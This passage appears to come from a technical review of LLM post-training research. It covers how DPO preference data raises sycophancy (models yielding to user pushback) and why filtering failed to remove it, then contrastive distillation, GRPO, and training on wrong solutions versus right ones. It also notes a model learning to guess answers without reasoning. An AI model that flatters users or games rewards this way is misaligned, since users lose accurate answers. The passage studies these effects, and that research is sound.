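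The contrast between chosen and rejected responses contributed more to the rise than the chosen responses did. SFT on the chosen responses from the full Instruct dataset raised Olmo's rate to 21.3%, less than half the rise that DPO caused. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. One of these results is unreliable because the model failed to repeat its correct first answer on almost half the questions.

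These runs used Ai2's training settings, including the learning rate of $10^{-6}$ that was so harmful in the experiments with smaller models. Here, training on the original Qwen3 pairs slightly raised MMLU accuracy, to 57.7%.

### Why filtering did not remove it

To check whether the data rewarded agreeing with the user, Blank and colleagues searched the multi-turn conversations and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact. In all 11, both responses accepted the correction, and the chosen one was simply a better answer.

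They then had an AI judge rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's opinion. About 6% of both chosen and rejected responses endorsed it. In pairs where only one response endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Judging by these labels alone, training on the dataset should teach a model to correct its users.

Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy either. The filtering method compares the model's internal activity before and after DPO to find the direction in which it changed on the pushback questions, then removes the training pairs that point most strongly in that direction. In earlier work, the same method reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs.

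A second method scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would shift a model towards the chosen response. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made models at most three percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

With random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs, the rate instead rose steadily, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. This fits the results, though a better filter than the ones that failed might still work. It is also unclear what in an ordinary answer from Qwen3 32B teaches a model to back down.

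The practical advice is to choose source models with similar rates of sycophancy, or to use a judge and a large pool of models. But developers can only match models on traits that have been measured, and the judged pairs still raised Olmo's sycophancy rate by almost nine points.

### Contrasting two models at every token

A preference pair labels each response as a whole. Some researchers now compare a strong and a weak model at each token instead, which gives more control over what the contrast teaches. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called cOPD, which builds on *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a stronger model (the teacher) computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.

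cOPD adds a teacher that is weaker than the student. It trains on a token only if the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers, with a margin of at least five percentage points on each side. The loss at each position is

$$\ell = -\sum_v m_v\, \pi_\theta(v)\, \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_s(v)}{\pi_w(v)}\right),$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_w$ are the strong and the weak teacher, and $m_v$ is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for the rest. The function $\tanh$ keeps each weight between −1 and 1, so an extreme ratio cannot dominate.

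Suppose that the student has written "The sky is blue because air". The table shows three possible next words.

| Next word | Strong teacher | Student | Weak teacher | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scatters | 60% | 40% | 10% | +0.95 |
| reflects | 10% | 30% | 50% | −0.92 |
| bends | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0 |

Training makes "scatters" more likely and "reflects" less likely. It leaves "bends" alone, because the teachers do not disagree about it.

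Hou and colleagues compared cOPD with distillation from the strong teacher alone and with two methods that use several teachers. They trained only on prompts that the weak teacher failed all eight times and the strong teacher solved at least once. The first row uses three 1.5-billion-parameter models that were trained differently, and the other rows use models of different sizes.

| Task and models | Student before | Weak teacher | Strong teacher | Best other method | cOPD |
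|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, pass@16, 1.5B models | 69.4 | 39.9 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| Competition mathematics, pass@16, Qwen3 | 53.2 | 33.5 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| Instruction-following, Qwen3 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 27.1 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| Instruction-following, Llama | 17.8 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 21.7 |

The student outscored its strong teacher in two of these four settings. In mathematics, the lead is three problems out of 173, which could easily be chance. The three-point lead in instruction-following with Llama is more convincing because it was measured on about 6,900 prompts. On Omni-Math, a harder mathematics test with one attempt per problem, the student scored well below its strong teacher with both sets of models.

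Students trained with cOPD also outscored the strong teacher on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, but in several cases so did students trained with ordinary distillation. A student can evidently surpass its teacher on this test without the use of a weak model.

Without such limits, a contrast can make the student worse, as happened with an earlier method, W2S-OPD. It adds the difference between a good and a bad model's token scores to the student's own scores, and uses the result as the teacher. In the reading test with Llama models, this combined teacher gave a malformed opening a probability of 71.1%, compared with 1.25% under the strong teacher. The trained student began its answers in the wrong format, and its score fell from 54.2 to 3.4. Ignoring the formatting error raised the score only to 34.7.

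Hou and colleagues also tested each half of cOPD separately on the 1.5B models. Raising only the probability of tokens the strong teacher favoured gave a pass@16 of 76.9 on the competition problems and raised single-attempt accuracy on Omni-Math from 16.8% to 21.0%. Lowering only the probability of tokens the weak teacher favoured gave a pass@16 of 72.8 and an Omni-Math accuracy of 26.8%. Learning what to avoid from a model worse than itself therefore improved the student's single-attempt accuracy more than learning what to prefer did, but the student solved fewer problems within 16 attempts.

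## Learning from wrong solutions in mathematics

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check each answer, so a response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A sub-optimal response is then a wrong one, and Claim A becomes that only correct solutions are useful. The ceiling claim is trivially true for any problem with a correct solution in the data, since nothing scores higher than correct, so it is more interesting when the data contains only wrong solutions. Most of the dispute in this area is about Claim C, which concerns whether training lets a model solve problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of tries.

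### Comparing each answer with its group

Developers usually train on such tasks with RLVR, the last stage in Olmo 3's training. The most common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several answers to a problem from the current model, scores them, and gives each one an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

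Training raises the likelihood of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The total upward push on the two correct answers equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones, at 3.46. Some later versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.

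| Correct answers out of 8 | Push on each correct answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An answer with the rarer outcome, whether correct or wrong, has a stronger effect on training. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because no answer differs from the average.

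### Only right answers or only wrong ones

GRPO learns from right and wrong answers together. To find out what each contributes, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each kind separately. They sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained one version of the model only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely.

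The table shows pass@1, which is accuracy with a single attempt, and pass@256 on three tests.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
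| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and did not lower accuracy at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but with as few as four attempts the model scored lower than it had before training (81.6 against 83.7). The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 amounts to two problems.

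This is strong evidence against Claim A. It is also evidence against the ceiling claim, because the model improved even though the best response in the wrong-only data scored zero. But the model could already solve nearly all the MATH problems within 256 tries, so training mostly made it solve them more reliably.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with the reasoning mode turned off. Wrong-only training brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% the same model scores with reasoning turned on. Right-only training brought no improvement.

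### Why variety survives

The two kinds of training affect the alternatives to a sampled token differently. Let $\pi_s$ be the probability of the token that the model sampled and $\pi_v$ that of any other token. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, one update changes the raw scores of these tokens in proportion to

$$\text{sampled: } R\,\pi_s(1-\pi_s), \qquad \text{other: } -R\,\pi_s\pi_v,$$

where $R$ is +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. A correct answer therefore lowers the score of every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. A wrong answer does the reverse, and the likeliest alternatives gain most, as in the squeezing effect.

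Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways, two of which work. The table shows the effect of one update of size one.

| First step | Before | After rewarding the common correct step | After penalising the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | 50% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Correct, rare | 10% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Wrong | 40% | 30.8% | 30.6% |

Both updates lower the probability of the wrong step by about the same amount, but only the first also lowers that of the rare correct step. Right-only training rewards the rare step whenever the model samples it, but the model samples it a fifth as often as the common one, so the gap in probability between them tends to grow. The rare step may be the only one that works on some harder problem, and losing it lowers pass@256.

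Wrong-only training also stops by itself on any problem the model no longer gets wrong, because there are no mistakes left to penalise. It barely changes the probabilities of tokens that the model is almost certain of, such as those in ordinary grammar, since $1-\pi_s$ is then close to zero. In the experiments, the *entropy* of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, stayed near its original level with wrong-only training but fell quickly with right-only training.

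Training only on wrong answers made the model noticeably worse after several hundred updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest training on both right and wrong answers, but giving the right ones a tenth of the weight. On MATH, this matched PPO's pass@1 of 76.6, reached a slightly higher pass@256 of 96.7, and did not deteriorate in the same way.

### Where wrong-only training fails

Since wrong-only training favours answers the model is already likely to give, it should help only if those are often correct. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* with two models, on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that were very hard for both models. "Both" in the table refers to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

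| Model and test | Before | Wrong only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Wrong-only training taught the models nothing about the puzzles. Wu and colleagues conclude that it works only where a model already has the skill, as measured by its pass@k before training. Llama's results in mathematics fit this conclusion poorly, because wrong-only training did slightly better than right-only training even though they class Llama as a weak match for the task.

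In the last column, wrong puzzle answers were useless alone, but adding them to the right ones raised Qwen's score from 24.8 to 42.6. A model that is almost never right needs correct answers to learn from, and it also benefits from wrong ones.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three starting models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, improved when trained on only right or only wrong answers, but improved more with both. Training it on only wrong answers matched DAPO at 32 attempts but did not beat it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base did not improve steadily when trained on only wrong answers, and it eventually produced garbled text because training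 kept moving probability away from likely tokens. With only right answers, it learned to guess the answer without working it out.

Tang and colleagues conclude that training only on wrong answers helps only certain models. They got the best results by giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. Training only on wrong answers also produced the most new word sequences, and training only on right answers produced the fewest. They interpret this as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also count as new, so the measure is weak evidence of discovery.

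### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Huayu Chen, the lead author of the NCA paper, later worked on a way to learn from wrong answers without reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, begin with the observation that a model's answers are a mixture of its right and wrong ones. If $\rho$ is the share that is correct, $\pi^+$ the distribution of correct answers and $\pi^-$ the distribution of wrong ones, then

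$$\rho\,\pi^+ + (1-\rho)\,\pi^- = \pi_{\text{old}}.$$

The aim is to train a policy $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in its place and rearranging gives the distribution of wrong answers that the policy implies:

$$\pi_\theta^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - \rho\,\pi_\theta}{1-\rho}.$$

*Negative-aware fine-tuning* (NFT) trains $\pi_\theta$ to make correct answers likely, as SFT would, and trains $\pi_\theta^-$ to make wrong answers likely. The formula for $\pi_\theta^-$ contains $\pi_\theta$ with a minus sign, so making a wrong answer more likely under $\pi_\theta^-$ makes it less likely under $\pi_\theta$.

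Suppose that a model is right 25% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If the trained policy still gives that answer 30% of the time, the answer's implied probability among wrong answers is also 30%. If the policy never gives it, the implied probability rises to 40%, which is the answer's actual share of the original model's wrong answers (30 out of 75). The log-likelihood cannot rise any further, so the gain from suppressing a wrong answer is finite, unlike in DPO.

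Huayu Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO make identical updates if each batch of answers is used for only one update and NFT gives harder problems a suitable extra weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, originally a practical trick, can be derived from the NFT loss. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | Right answers only | NFT | DAPO |
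|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

Training on right answers alone produced about 80% of the 32B model's gain, and Huayu Chen and colleagues attribute the other 20% to the wrong answers. That split depends on counting the right answers first. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training on wrong answers alone improved MATH performance more than training on right ones did, so a model probably learns much of the same thing from both.

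### Copying wrong solutions

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, found that SFT on wrong solutions can help a model a great deal, even though SFT makes the responses it trains on more likely, mistakes included. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions from a public DeepSeek-R1 dataset. The solutions were either all correct or all wrong, and both sets covered the same problems. On AIME 2024, the model scored 52.75% after training on correct solutions and 41.67% after training on wrong ones. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.00%.

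A long solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, and in these solutions R1 often checked its work and tried another approach. The 14B model evidently learned a lot from a stronger model's reasoning, even when it failed. Yang and colleagues then developed a method that splits each wrong solution into steps and reduces the penalty on steps that two other models both judge correct.

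This result weakens Claim A even for SFT, where it was closest to true, although the correct solutions still worked better. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that wrong solutions can be the better choice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B. Training on correct and on wrong solutions gave almost the same average in mathematics (53.51 and 53.48), but the model trained on wrong solutions scored 66.19 on general reasoning, compared with 51.44 for the one trained on correct solutions.

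However, most of the solutions labelled wrong may have been right. Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors in the 3,660 mathematics solutions labelled wrong, and it attributed 2,599 of them to the evaluation system. In later work that uses the same categories, the evaluation-system category covers incorrect reference answers and failures to read the model's answer.

A second dataset, built from the general-knowledge test MMLU, had this problem in only 23% of cases. Training on its wrong solutions gave a smaller and less consistent advantage on other subjects. The 7B model scored 54.05 in mathematics after training on wrong solutions and 50.44 after training on correct ones, but the 14B model did slightly worse with wrong solutions and the 32B model showed no difference.

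SFT on wrong solutions also seems to stop helping after reinforcement learning. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tried it on three models already trained with GRPO, and all three got worse on average. DPO with ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected responses also lowered the averages.

They then trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions, giving it the highest reward when well-formatted, coherent reasoning led to a wrong final answer. Using these solutions as rejected responses gave the best average for all three models.

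| Averages of seven tests | GRPO | Then SFT on wrong solutions | Then DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO, convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are recalculated from the seven individual scores, because the paper's own averages divide their sum by eight. The gains over GRPO are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, much less than the 2.03% given in the paper's summary, and could be due to chance. The result is also hard to reconcile with the programming experiments by Cai and colleagues, in which near misses worked less well as rejected responses than less likely failures did. Di and colleagues show more clearly that ordinary wrong solutions can do harm, as in the 3B model's fall of more than four points.

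### Can training exceed what the model could already sample?

Pass@k offers a way to test Claim C. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2%. Its average pass@1 is 11%, and its average pass@256 is 99.7%, because it almost always solves even the harder problem at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

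Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given few tries at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its RLVR-trained version. Results were similar in programming and visual mathematics.

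One objection is that a base model might reach the right number by luck. This is unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. To check for luck in mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In a grade-school set, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one valid solution.

They also found that the base model solved nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. They then measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could readily have written them, though this check covered only two problems.

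They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, and that the base model sets the limit. In their comparison of six algorithms, the trained models were still far below that limit, with pass@1 more than 40 points lower than the base model's pass@256.

This limit comes from the model's own responses rather than from the best response in a dataset. RLVR trains on responses that the model generates, so a response it practically never gives will not be there to reinforce. A dataset from a stronger model can include such responses. Yue and colleagues found that SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised a 7B model's pass@k well above the base model's across the whole range they tested. That result contradicts Claim C for training in general, but it is not evidence against the ceiling claim, because the better solutions were in the data.

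### What a falling pass@k proves

The main reply is that a model can make real gains even when its total falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves once in eight tries already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. Most RLVR updates come from such problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

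Jinkun Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems stopped being solvable. A few of the apparent gains must be luck. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and even if training has taught it nothing, it has a 23% chance of at least one success in the next 256.

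Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO would ignore these problems, but here every wrong answer counted as −1, so training made all eight less likely. Although the data contained no correct responses, this raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard tests. Training on problems that the model already solved more often tended to lower pass@256.

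They turned this into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which concentrates on problems with few or no correct answers and gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The table shows pass@256.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
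| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG avoided the usual loss, but it clearly exceeded the base model only on AIME, by three problems out of 30. This result shows that training need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but it is only slight evidence that training can expand that range. The method by Zhu and colleagues, which gives right answers a small weight, did not fully prevent the loss here, since its pass@256 on OlympiadBench was about four points below the base model's.

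*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) reports that the losses fall mainly on the same kind of problem, where the base model sometimes finds the correct answer but usually gives another. In tests on one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, protecting those problems during training kept most of them solvable.

Researchers still disagree about whether a different kind of training would go further. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, but also cites work by Liu and colleagues, who hold that much longer reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead of its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supported the more sceptical view,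 finding that RLVR changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

The strongest evidence for Claim C comes from fairly short training runs on open models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would overcome the limit.
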